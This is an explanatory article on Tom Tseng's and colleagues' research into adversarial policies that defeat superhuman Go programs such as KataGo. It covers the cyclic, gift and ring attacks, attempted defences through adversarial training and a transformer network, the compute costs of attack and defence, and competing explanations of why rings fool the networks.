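# Tom Tseng on what the failures of Go programs imply for the robustness of highly capable AI

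## How Go programs play, and how they were beaten

Computer programs have played Go better than any human since about 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Yet the strongest programs can still lose repeatedly to opponents that a beginner could beat. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) draw two claims from this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first is that average-case capability (how well a system does in the situations it usually meets) does not bring worst-case robustness (how well it does when someone searches for situations where it fails), even when the system is far better than any human. The second is that an attacker can often train a winning opponent with a small fraction of the computing used to train the program it beats.

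Tom Tseng, the first author, is a research engineer at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. Tseng's FAR.AI staff page lists degrees from Carnegie Mellon and MIT and earlier work at the companies Gather and Cruise. Tseng first worked on the subject as third of eleven authors on the study that found the weakness, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published in 2023. For the 2024 study, which tested whether the weakness could be repaired, Tseng wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments. Tseng and colleagues first presented it at NextGenAISafety, a workshop at ICML 2024. A revised version, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), appeared in the AI alignment track of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. Most of Tseng's later publications concern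 the robustness of language models.

### The game and the program

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once played. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board. A group is "alive" when no sequence of enemy moves can capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces that the opponent cannot both fill. Stones that can no longer escape capture are "dead", even while they are still on the board. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, since two players could otherwise capture and recapture forever. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board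 wins.

Both studies attack KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019 and which was the strongest open-source Go program when the researchers did their work. It has two working parts, which Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare to a human player's intuition and simulation. The first is a neural network. Given a board position, it produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The second part is a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. At each of KataGo's own turns in the tree, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

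V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the network's average evaluation of the positions already examined after *c*, and P(c) is the probability the network assigns to *c*. N is the number of positions examined so far from the current point onwards, n(c) is the number examined after *c*, and α is a constant. The first term steers the search towards moves that have turned out well, and the second towards moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same formula with the signs reversed, so it follows the replies worst for KataGo. When the search stops, KataGo generally plays the move it has explored most.

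The number of positions a program searches before each move is called the number of visits, and more visits make the program stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network played like a weak professional with no search and was superhuman beyond 128 visits. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 points above the best human on the Elo rating scale, a gap at which the human should win fewer than one game in thirty. These estimates are extrapolated through chains of matches between programs, but the attack experiments used visit counts so far above the superhuman threshold that its exact value matters little.

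KataGo's network learns by self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search selected, and its estimates of the chance of winning towards the actual results. A better network improves the search, which then produces better examples to learn from. Self-play could reasonably be expected to make the program robust, because each copy faces an opponent that is trying to beat it, so training should expose and remove easy exploits. Mathematicians have also proved that idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but this guarantee does not extend to real training runs.

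### How the attack works

The attackers in the 2022 study could show the program under attack, the victim, any position and see its network's output, but they could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this much access. The attackers' own program, the adversary, could only place stones and pass, like any other player. The victim stayed fixed throughout, as a released product would.

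They began with a small network with random weights and trained it by a modified form of KataGo's own method. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. They also changed the search. An ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with the player's own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of the player. The adversary's search instead sampled the victim's replies from the victim's network. This is a perfect model of a victim that does not search, but it underestimates one that does. A more faithful variant reran the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns, but it took too much computation for general use.

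An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers strengthened the victim in stages. In the longer of their two main runs, the adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough (more than half its games at first, three quarters later), they replaced the victim with a later version. Once the adversary was playing the strongest network, they raised the victim's search in steps from one visit per move to 131,072.

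The first attack this procedure produced was the pass attack. The adversary secures one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, places a few stones in KataGo's area and passes. KataGo also passes, which ends the game. Human players would agree that the stray stones are dead and that KataGo has won easily. The standard rules for computer Go, however, credit an empty region to a player only if it borders that player's stones alone. The stray stones therefore kept KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counted in full. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after only 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one day of work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100). After KataGo's last move in these games, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and its predicted lead averaged about 135 points, but it lost by an average of 86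 points.

Some Go players objected that this was a quirk of scoring, not a real defeat. That objection is fair for anyone who uses KataGo to study human games. But KataGo had trained on these rules, and the researchers had set it to play by them, so the mistake was KataGo's. Wang and colleagues fixed it easily with a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patch made KataGo only a little weaker, though it introduced a small new vulnerability, because passing is the only good move in some positions.

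The researchers then repeated the attack against the patched program, and Tseng did the training and ran the experiments. This produced the cyclic attack. The adversary first sets up a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, linking its own stones into a ring. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, for reasons that are still uncertain, so KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring.

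In one game, KataGo, playing at 1,600 visits, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began placing its inner stones, which looked doomed, at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with simple moves that a person with a few months' experience might find, but it made none of them. Across many games, the network's estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

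### The results

The table gives the record of the finished adversary, as Wang and colleagues report it. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
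| KataGo, unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

Fifty games is a small sample, and the adversary's true win rate at 10 million visits could be from just under 60% to just over 80%. Even the lower figure would be remarkable, because at that setting KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search does help. In ten positions from lost games, chosen as KataGo's last chance to win, raising the search from 1,600 visits to 500,000 produced a winning move in eight. But as the adversary trained against stronger victims, its traps took deeper search to detect. In five such positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion.

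Tseng also tested the adversary, without retraining it, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It won one game in sixteen against Leela Zero and one in twenty-eight against ELF OpenGo, even though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. The best humans almost never beat these programs. The results show that the flaw is not peculiar to KataGo, but they are weak evidence of how often an adversary trained against the other two programs would beat them.

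People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor and strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer assistance, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on the online server KGS. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other players have since used the method against several more programs.

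The adversary is a poor Go player. A coauthor who was a novice beat it with both colours, and when the team put it on KGS for a month, it played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It was at a disadvantage there because its search treated each human as if they were KataGo. Still, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost anyone who has learned the game beats the adversary. Wang and colleagues had made such a circle their test of a real exploit, because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would only have shown that better Go was possible. Earlier theorists had argued that such circles fade away as players of games like Go become highly skilled.

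### Three measures of robustness

A win rate against one adversary is a rough guide to how robust a program is. Tseng and colleagues wanted something more exact for testing defences, so they proposed three measures. A program can do well on one of them and badly on another.

A program is *human-robust* if it makes no losing blunders that an ordinary player would avoid. Tseng and colleagues define this with a thought experiment. An all-knowing observer watches the program play and may at any point hand some decisions to a person of ordinary skill, who has no hindsight. The program fails if there is a point at which that person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses the point because a person can't fairly be expected to know in advance where a superhuman program will go wrong. The definition is relative to a set of opponents, in this case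 those that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing and query access to the program. KataGo fails because an amateur facing the cyclic attack would capture the adversary's inner group, which has few liberties and no defence, before the ring came into danger.

*Training-compute robustness* at level *p* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at least a share 1 − *p* of its games against the victim, while using no more compute per move than the victim does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments can only give an upper bound, which is the compute used to train an adversary that succeeds. Even without an experiment, we know that an attacker could always use as much compute as the victim's makers did and train an equal, which would win half the games. The most useful measure is therefore the attacker's training compute as a share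 of the victim's.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the finished cyclic adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, or 2,223 GPU-days against at least 15,881. The 2024 study uses a higher estimate for KataGo, 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to about 10%. But after 750 GPU-days, less than 5% of KataGo's training compute on either estimate, a half-trained version of the adversary was already winning 65% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

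Tseng and colleagues call their third measure, *inference-compute robustness*, more speculative. It tracks how quickly the victim's results improve when it searches more, because a robust system should be able to catch its own mistakes if it has time to check its work. As a baseline, they play the victim against a copy of itself that keeps a fixed number of visits, and track how the victim's win rate climbs as it gets more visits. If its win rate against an adversary climbs much more slowly, extra search is not fixing the fault. Against the original cyclic adversary, KataGo needed about 2,400 times as much search, from 4,096 visits to 10 million, to cut its loss rate from 97% to 72%.

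## Three attempts to defend KataGo

Before the attacks appeared, nobody had trained KataGo to withstand an opponent built only to exploit it, so simple defenses might have been enough. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested three: training KataGo on positions from the cyclic attack, training it in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Both kinds of training stopped the original cyclic adversary, but all three defended programs lost to adversaries trained against them.

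### Why Go should be an easy case

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go ought to be an easy setting in which to make a program robust, so these failures matter more than they would in a harder one. KataGo plays far better than any human, so general weakness can't explain its losses. It might have explained the results of earlier work, in which adversaries beat simulated humanoids that were less skilled than people. An attacker in Go also has few options. On each turn it can only pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter any pixel.

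In principle, it should also be possible to make a Go program more robust without making it play worse. Image classifiers that resist tampering can be less accurate on ordinary pictures. But Go is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and a perfect player would leave an opponent nothing to exploit, so better play and greater robustness are ultimately the same goal. The defenders also had a clear target, because people understand the cyclic attack well enough to copy it and can easily teach a novice to stop it.

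Go's large board does favour the attacker. The adversaries' characteristic attacks work only on boards of 11 by 11 or larger, and KataGo's developer regards 8-by-8 Go as tentatively solved. A program can be robust on a tiny board by playing almost perfectly. Tseng and colleagues used the full board because they do not expect AI systems to come that close to perfection at complicated real-world tasks.

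A defence can be tested against a fixed attack, which does not change after the defence is built, or an adaptive one, in which the attacker trains a new adversary, or trains an old one further, against the defended program. The adaptive test is the one that matters for a released program, because attackers can keep training after its makers have stopped. The adversaries again used 600 visits per move in every test, while some victims had only 512. The three adversaries that played those victims still won between 55% and 91% of games when their own search was cut to 64 visits, so they were not winning by looking further ahead.

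### Training on attack positions

KataGo's developers made the first repair, using a method that had worked before. KataGo had once misplayed the "flying dagger", a notoriously difficult opening sequence in the corner, and they had corrected this by adding positions from the sequence to its training. In December 2022 they began to do the same with the cyclic attack, starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way, so that KataGo would learn from the outcomes. As Go players online found other arrangements of the ring, the developers added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

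The networks trained this way no longer lost to the original cyclic adversary, but they remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the May 2023 network, which had received five months of the new training, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network, which had received a year of the training and was superhuman from about 64 visits. They continued training the May adversary against successive KataGo releases and called the result the continuous adversary. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

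The continuous adversary still wins by capturing a ring, but it builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence reduced the number of shapes that worked. If so, KataGo learned something about rings in general from the training, but not enough to protect it.

To look for other weaknesses, they took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, and trained it against the December network. The training produced the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits.

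The gift attack depends on a group of the adversary's stones that is as good as dead inside KataGo's territory. The group has one safe enclosed space and needs a second to live. A single KataGo stone stands where that second space could form. KataGo needlessly adds a stone next to it, and the adversary captures the pair with one move. KataGo cannot immediately capture the stone that took the pair, because doing so would restore the whole board to its position before KataGo offered the gift, and the superko rule forbids that. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next move to complete the second space, so the group lives.

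One game on the project's web page *Positional adversarial training* shows how long the preparation can take. KataGo, playing White at 512 visits, put its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The adversary made incursions into KataGo's territory, including at moves 117 and 127, with stones that correct play would eventually have captured. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, harmlessly, and kept doing so in two parts of the board. At move 263 the adversary secured one enclosed space at the top, so its group there would come back to life if KataGo offered two stones there again. KataGo did so at move 344. The adversary captured them at move 345, the superko rule prevented KataGo from recapturing, and the adversary completed its second space at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

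A human would not offer the stones. The blunder is stranger still because KataGo had trained under superko rules, its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, and offering the stones would gain nothing even without the rule. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan et al., 2024), a blog post about the study, calls the blunder inexplicable. KataGo's developer offered an explanation in the comments on the post. In these positions, the network's predictions stay the same whichever version of the superko rule applies. Similar shapes turn up fairly often in normal games, where the moves have come in a different order and offering the stones does no harm. The network may have learned that the shape is harmless and missed the rare case in which it isn't.

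The developer's account also fits the attack's main limitation. The disaster is only two or three moves away, so KataGo usually finds it with a little more search, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply beyond 1,024 visits. Pelrine, who had already learned the cyclic attack, carried out the gift attack against KataGo at one visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new adversaries to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the continuous adversary won 3% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary further against this newest network. It learned to draw KataGo into forming a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped while its win rate was still rising, because training against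 a victim that searches deeply had come to require a lot of compute.

This big-ring adversary also won 35% of games against the older December network at 65,536 visits, more than the continuous adversary had won. So the weakness predated the latest training, and the earlier attack had not exposed it. The big ring was also easier for people to use. Pelrine needed more than twenty attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the continuous adversary's method, but only three to beat it at 4,096 visits with a big ring.

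### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had trained on a small number of attack positions and waited for outsiders to find the next weakness. Tseng and colleagues tried to both find the weaknesses and train against them. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until the victim's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played real games against the adversary instead of starting from hand-written positions, which takes more games but doesn't require an expert to write the positions.

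These games against the adversary made up 18% of the victim's training games, and the rest were self-play. The victim learned only from its own moves, so each game against the adversary supplied half as much data as a self-play game, and together they supplied about 10% of the training data. When Tseng and colleagues tried raising that share to 20% or more, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and when they tried 5% or less, it learned the defence more slowly.

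Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. But it rarely reached 100%, even though an amateur could refute its opponents' strategy. At four visits, all nine victims remained easy to beat.

The adversaries kept finding new kinds of ring. The first put a small living group inside the ring, the second a very large group, and the ninth a compact diamond of four stones. A person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the victims had to learn each variation more or less separately.

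Tseng and colleagues kept the ninth adversary for the final test, so no victim trained against it. The adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also won 36% against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network and KataGo's developers had defended the network differently.

The ninth adversary descended from adversaries that had trained against every earlier version of the victim, an advantage that a real attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries with access only to the final victim. The first started from the same early version of the original adversary that had produced the gift attack. They called it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next move. It won 81% of games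 at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The second started from the finished cyclic adversary and passes on its first few moves. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The atari adversary exploits responses that are normally good, such as defending a bamboo joint. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones of one colour, side by side, with a narrow gap between them. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other and the pairs stay connected. It is normally one of the strongest connections in Go. In a game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the victim, playing White at 512 visits, had built a large ring that included several such joints by move 102. The adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding it. At move 217 it threatened to split a joint, and the victim connected at 218 and again at 220, using up one of the ring's liberties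 each time. At 222 the victim made a fatal mistake, and the adversary captured the whole ring. The victim could have saved itself by capturing some of the adversary's many vulnerable stones.

The final victim held off both new adversaries at 4,096 visits, the best result any of the defences achieved against a newly trained attack. But this doesn't show that the program is safe at that level of search, because the ninth adversary won there after training against the final victim at no more than 512 visits. Progress in training is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

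The nine rounds were also less thorough than they sound. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against victims using 16 or more visits, and Tseng and colleagues cut some of these runs short to save compute. Several victims therefore trained against weak adversaries. A longer series with stronger adversaries might have produced a more robust program, but nobody has shown this.

The defence also seems to have made KataGo weaker overall. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim, with 4,096 visits each. Tseng and colleagues put the difference at 107 Elo points, which still leaves the defended program far above any human. They had accepted such a loss in advance. The trials with different mixtures suggest that games against a weak, peculiar opponent can crowd out what the network learns about ordinary Go, so robustness and strength can compete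 during training even if they don't conflict in a perfect player. The researchers had also switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play, such as handicap games, so the attack games may not account for the whole loss.

### A different kind of network

Besides their training, the programs known to fall for the cyclic attack had convolutional networks in common, as far as anyone knew. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from adjacent points, so information about distant points arrives only after many layers. Such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on a large ring. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer, so perhaps it could evaluate the ring as a whole.

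No one had trained a strong Go program of this kind by self-play, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch. They followed KataGo's method closely, but did not train the program on cyclic positions or games against an adversary. They started with a four-layer network, then moved to eight layers and finally sixteen. With the same amount of search, the final network was weaker than a good convolutional one.

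Accounts of its strength differ. Tseng and colleagues wrote in their blog post that they had trained it to superhuman levels. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on the program, rates it just below superhuman at 32,768 visits, and the published paper uses both "top-human" and "superhuman". The estimates in the paper's appendix explain most of the disagreement. They put the program's Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits and 3,974 with 65,536, when the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. By these estimates, the program is superhuman only with the larger amount of search, and by less than 100 points.

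Its games against people suggest about the same level, so "top-human" is the safer description. A version that searched 65,536 positions per move, slightly weakened by running its search in parallel, reached ninth place on KGS. It also won two of three games against professionals. Its one loss was to Ryan Li, a professional of the fourth rank, who played the flying dagger. KataGo's developers had corrected that opening by hand, but this program had never trained on its positions. In the rematch Li agreed to avoid the flying dagger, and the program won.

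The original cyclic adversary loses to human amateurs. Without further training, it still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, enough for the transformer to play at a professional level. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found this easier than any of the attacks on KataGo's December 2023 network.

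A small test shows how specific the fault is. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning because White's stones formed a ring that White could not save. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly as well. The flaw therefore does not require a convolutional network, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it.

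Other designs may do somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers. On a set of cyclic positions, ResTNet made fewer mistakes than a convolutional network of similar size, but it still made some. According to the KataGo training site in September 2026, KataGo's training has since moved to transformers, so the 2024 program is a poor guide to how well the design can play.

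### What the defences achieved

The table compares the adversaries' win rates at three levels of search. A dash means Tseng and colleagues listed no figure for that setting in their main results.

| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | original cyclic | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | continuous | – | 65% | 27% |
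| KataGo, May 2024 | big-ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| Final victim of nine rounds | ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| Final victim of nine rounds | atari | 81% | 4% | – |
| Final victim of nine rounds | stalling | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | original cyclic | 2.5% | – | – |
| Vision transformer | cyclic, trained further | – | – | 78% |

Training against attacks made KataGo harder to beat. The undefended network still lost 72% of its games at 10 million visits, while the final network from the nine rounds of training lost 42% to its strongest known opponent with less than a hundredth as much search. Successful attacks also took more computing to find than those against undefended KataGo. The transformer gives no similar evidence of progress, but it had no training against attacks and was a much weaker player to begin with.

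Fixed attacks were easy to stop. Once the defenders trained the victim on an adversary's games or positions, that adversary's win rate usually fell to a few percent or less, as long as the victim searched more than a handful of positions per move. The project's overview, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls this a positive signal. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might yet produce a Go program that nobody can reliably exploit.

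## Whether attack is cheap, and why the flaw survives

The claim that attackers need only a small share of the victim's computing comes from dividing the adversary's training compute by the victim's. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days to train and its victim took 28,296, so the attack used 5% as much compute. The table shows the same calculation for the main attacks in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* Most of the adversaries started from an older one. Their totals include the older adversary's training, which the "new training" column leaves out.

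| Adversary | Victim | Adversary's total GPU-days | New training only | Victim's total GPU-days | Adversary's total as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | KataGo, 2022 | 2,223 | 2,223 | 21,681 | 10% |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,865 | about 1,700 | 33,482 | 6% |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 33,482 | 13% |
| Big-ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 293 | 41,511 | 9% |
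| Ninth | Final victim of nine rounds | 7,337 | 1,005 | 28,296 | 26% |
| Atari | Final victim of nine rounds | 1,401 | 1,237 | 28,296 | 5% |
| Stalling | Final victim of nine rounds | 2,434 | 211 | 28,296 | 9% |
| Cyclic, trained further | Vision transformer | 2,632 | 409 | 563 | 467% |

### What the percentages compare

The totals apply to an attacker who starts from nothing. Someone who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days to produce the big-ring adversary, or about three days on a hundred GPUs. That is 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

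Very little of the victims' totals went on defence. Of the final victim's 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 had gone on KataGo's ordinary training for strength before the first round began. About 6,330 more went on training the adversaries that the victims practised against, and only 282, or 1%, on teaching the victims to beat them. If we count only the roughly 6,600 GPU-days of defensive effort, the atari adversary cost 21% as much as the defence, and the ninth adversary cost slightly more than the defence did. (The ninth adversary's total overlaps with the defenders', because their practice opponents were also its ancestors.)

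KataGo's developers used far less compute on defence. The program's total training compute rose by about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. Only a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started from attack positions, and if these took about as much compute as the others, they account for fewer than 100 GPU-days. The 9% figure for the big-ring adversary therefore compares the compute used for the attack with the compute used for all of KataGo's training, not just for defence. This is good evidence that using compute to make a program stronger adds little protection, but much weaker evidence of how a defender would fare after using 41,511 GPU-days on robustness.

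The percentages also depend on how much compute went into training the victim. KataGo's total nearly doubled between the 2022 network and the May 2024 one, so an attack using the same 2,223 GPU-days would have dropped from 10% to 5% without becoming any easier. The transformer's adversary took more than four times as much compute as the transformer itself, mostly because the transformer had so little training. Adapting the original cyclic adversary to beat the transformer took 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 spent on the transformer.

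The computing an attack needs also depends on how deeply the victim searches. After 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of games against the final victim at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary did against undefended KataGo. But beating the victim at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computing, and at 4,096 the attack mostly failed. The 5% figure is therefore for beating a program that searches fairly little. The ninth adversary, which also wins at 4,096 visits and beyond, required 26%.

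### Cheap to stop, expensive to find

In each of the nine rounds, however, the attack took more compute than the defence. Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in total, and learning to stop them took 282, about 18 times less. The gap was widest in the fourth round, with 1,195 GPU-days for the adversary and 8 for the victim. The exact ratio means little, since Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved 420 of those 1,195 GPU-days by starting the adversary against a victim that searched less.

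Both results can hold because they concern different tasks. Once a defender has a working adversary, they can generate as many examples of its attack as the victim needs, and the victim soon learns to beat it. But to be safe before any attack appears, the defender must first find the attacks, and so has to do the attacker's work repeatedly, while the attacker needs only one attack that the defender missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the "offense-defense balance", a term from the study of international conflict, favours the attacker.

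Which figure matters more depends on who can respond last. If the makers release a program and never update it, attackers can keep searching until something works. If the makers can collect lost games and retrain, each repair takes few resources, but the program has to lose games first. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update the victim while an attacker is still learning, but they did not test any.

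They also propose reducing the computation needed to find attacks, so that defenders can train on many more of them. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal signals instead of looking for real inputs that make it fail. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another method, MADRID, which trains no adversary and instead looks for situations in which a program fails, and contrasts it with the computationally intensive learned attack on KataGo. More efficient searches would also help attackers, so they would favour the defender only if the defender could use the results to block whole classes of attack.

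### What a failed search proves

The GPU-day figures are the amounts of compute these attacks happened to use. Other attacks may need less, and an attack that failed might have worked with different settings or more patience. The original cyclic attack nearly went undiscovered for this reason, which would have left KataGo looking robust. After patching the pass attack, the 2022 team doubted that their method could beat the stronger KataGo and considered cancelling the run. They kept it going because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped, as one of the researchers recalled in the comments on the post by Gleave and colleagues.

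The later runs were just as sensitive. In the fourth round, the adversary at first won only 3% of games against the new victim at 64 visits, and its win rate showed no sign of improving. Starting against the same victim at four visits worked better. The gift adversary's win rate collapsed when the researchers raised its opponent from 128 visits to 256 too early, and recovered when they reversed the change.

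In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied the problem systematically in simulated control tasks, where the adversary slightly distorts what a program observes. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one program often produced weak ones against another, so a test with few settings could make a program look robust when it wasn't. They used 2,328 learned attackers for each program, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Their attackers work differently from those in Go, but the problem of choosing settings is the same. Tseng and colleagues trained only two fresh adversaries against their final victim.

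### Why rings might fool a network

David Wu, KataGo's developer, gave the best-developed explanation in 2023, commenting as polytope on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of a convolutional network moves information only between neighbouring points, so KataGo has to count a large group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone. A simple rule would be to take the count from one side, add any liberties next to the current stone, and pass the total on. This works if the group branches without joining up with itself, but on a ring the count comes back to where it started.

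To see the error, suppose twelve stones form a line and only the first and seventh each touch an empty point, so the group has two liberties. The count is one at the first stone, rises to two at the seventh, and is still two at the twelfth, which is correct. If the line is instead a ring with the same two liberties, the twelfth stone touches the first. The count of two then returns to the first stone, where the rule adds the same liberty again and makes three. At the seventh stone it makes four. After a third lap the count is six, and a ring that the opponent could capture in two moves looks fairly safe.

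A correct rule would have to track which liberties it had already counted, and this would use more of the network's capacity. Wu argued that self-play puts little pressure on the network to learn such a rule, because large rings whose safety is in doubt probably arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. In professional Go, a notable case occurs only every few years and tends to make the news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single enclosed point, are common and cause no trouble, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

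The explanation fits several observations. When Wu edited misjudged positions to break the ring, the error disappeared, even when the enemy group inside was still surrounded. Other independently trained programs make the same mistake. Wu, posting as lightvector on the Go forum Life in 19x19, recalled seeing it in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo a couple of years before the discussion. The original adversary's low win rates against those two programs are consistent with a shared flaw. An experienced player who had studied its games suggested that it had memorised sequences that suit KataGo's habits, so another program can escape by accident if it prefers different moves.

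None of this shows what the network computes. The LessWrong post's author doubted that the explanation could be complete, since KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that the hypothesis predicts this success, because those problems contain no large ring. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion on Life in 19x19, the player Robert Jasiek objected that nobody had reverse-engineered the networks, so any account of what they had learned was guesswork. Wu was more confident, but put the chance that the explanation was broadly right at a little over 70%.

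### What the transformer result rules out

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had suspected from the start that convolutions caused the flaw. Commenting on the 2023 post by Gleave and colleagues, Gwern compared retraining KataGo to squeezing a balloon, because each repair moved the weakness elsewhere. One of the researchers replied that they had tried convolutional networks in which each layer covers a wider area, and the problem had not improved. That test was inconclusive because those networks had learned from KataGo's old games instead of playing their own.

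The transformer was a better test because it learned only from its own games, and it was still vulnerable to rings. Gwern conceded the point in the comments on the 2024 post by Tseng and colleagues, writing "looks like I was wrong". A program can therefore have the flaw without convolutions, though convolutions may still contribute to it in KataGo. The result also doesn't test the other half of Wu's hypothesis, the rarity of rings. In 2023 Wu wrote that transformers might or might not have the flaw.

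The hybrid network ResTNet suggests that design can still affect how serious the flaw is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was fully convolutional, and the other had a transformer block in place of every third convolutional block after the first. The paper tested both on 24 games from the original cyclic attack. The measured probability of a successful attack was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the hybrid. But the attack was fixed, with no new adversary trained against the hybrid. KataGo's defended networks had also done well against the original adversary before new adversaries beat them.

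### One family of attacks or many

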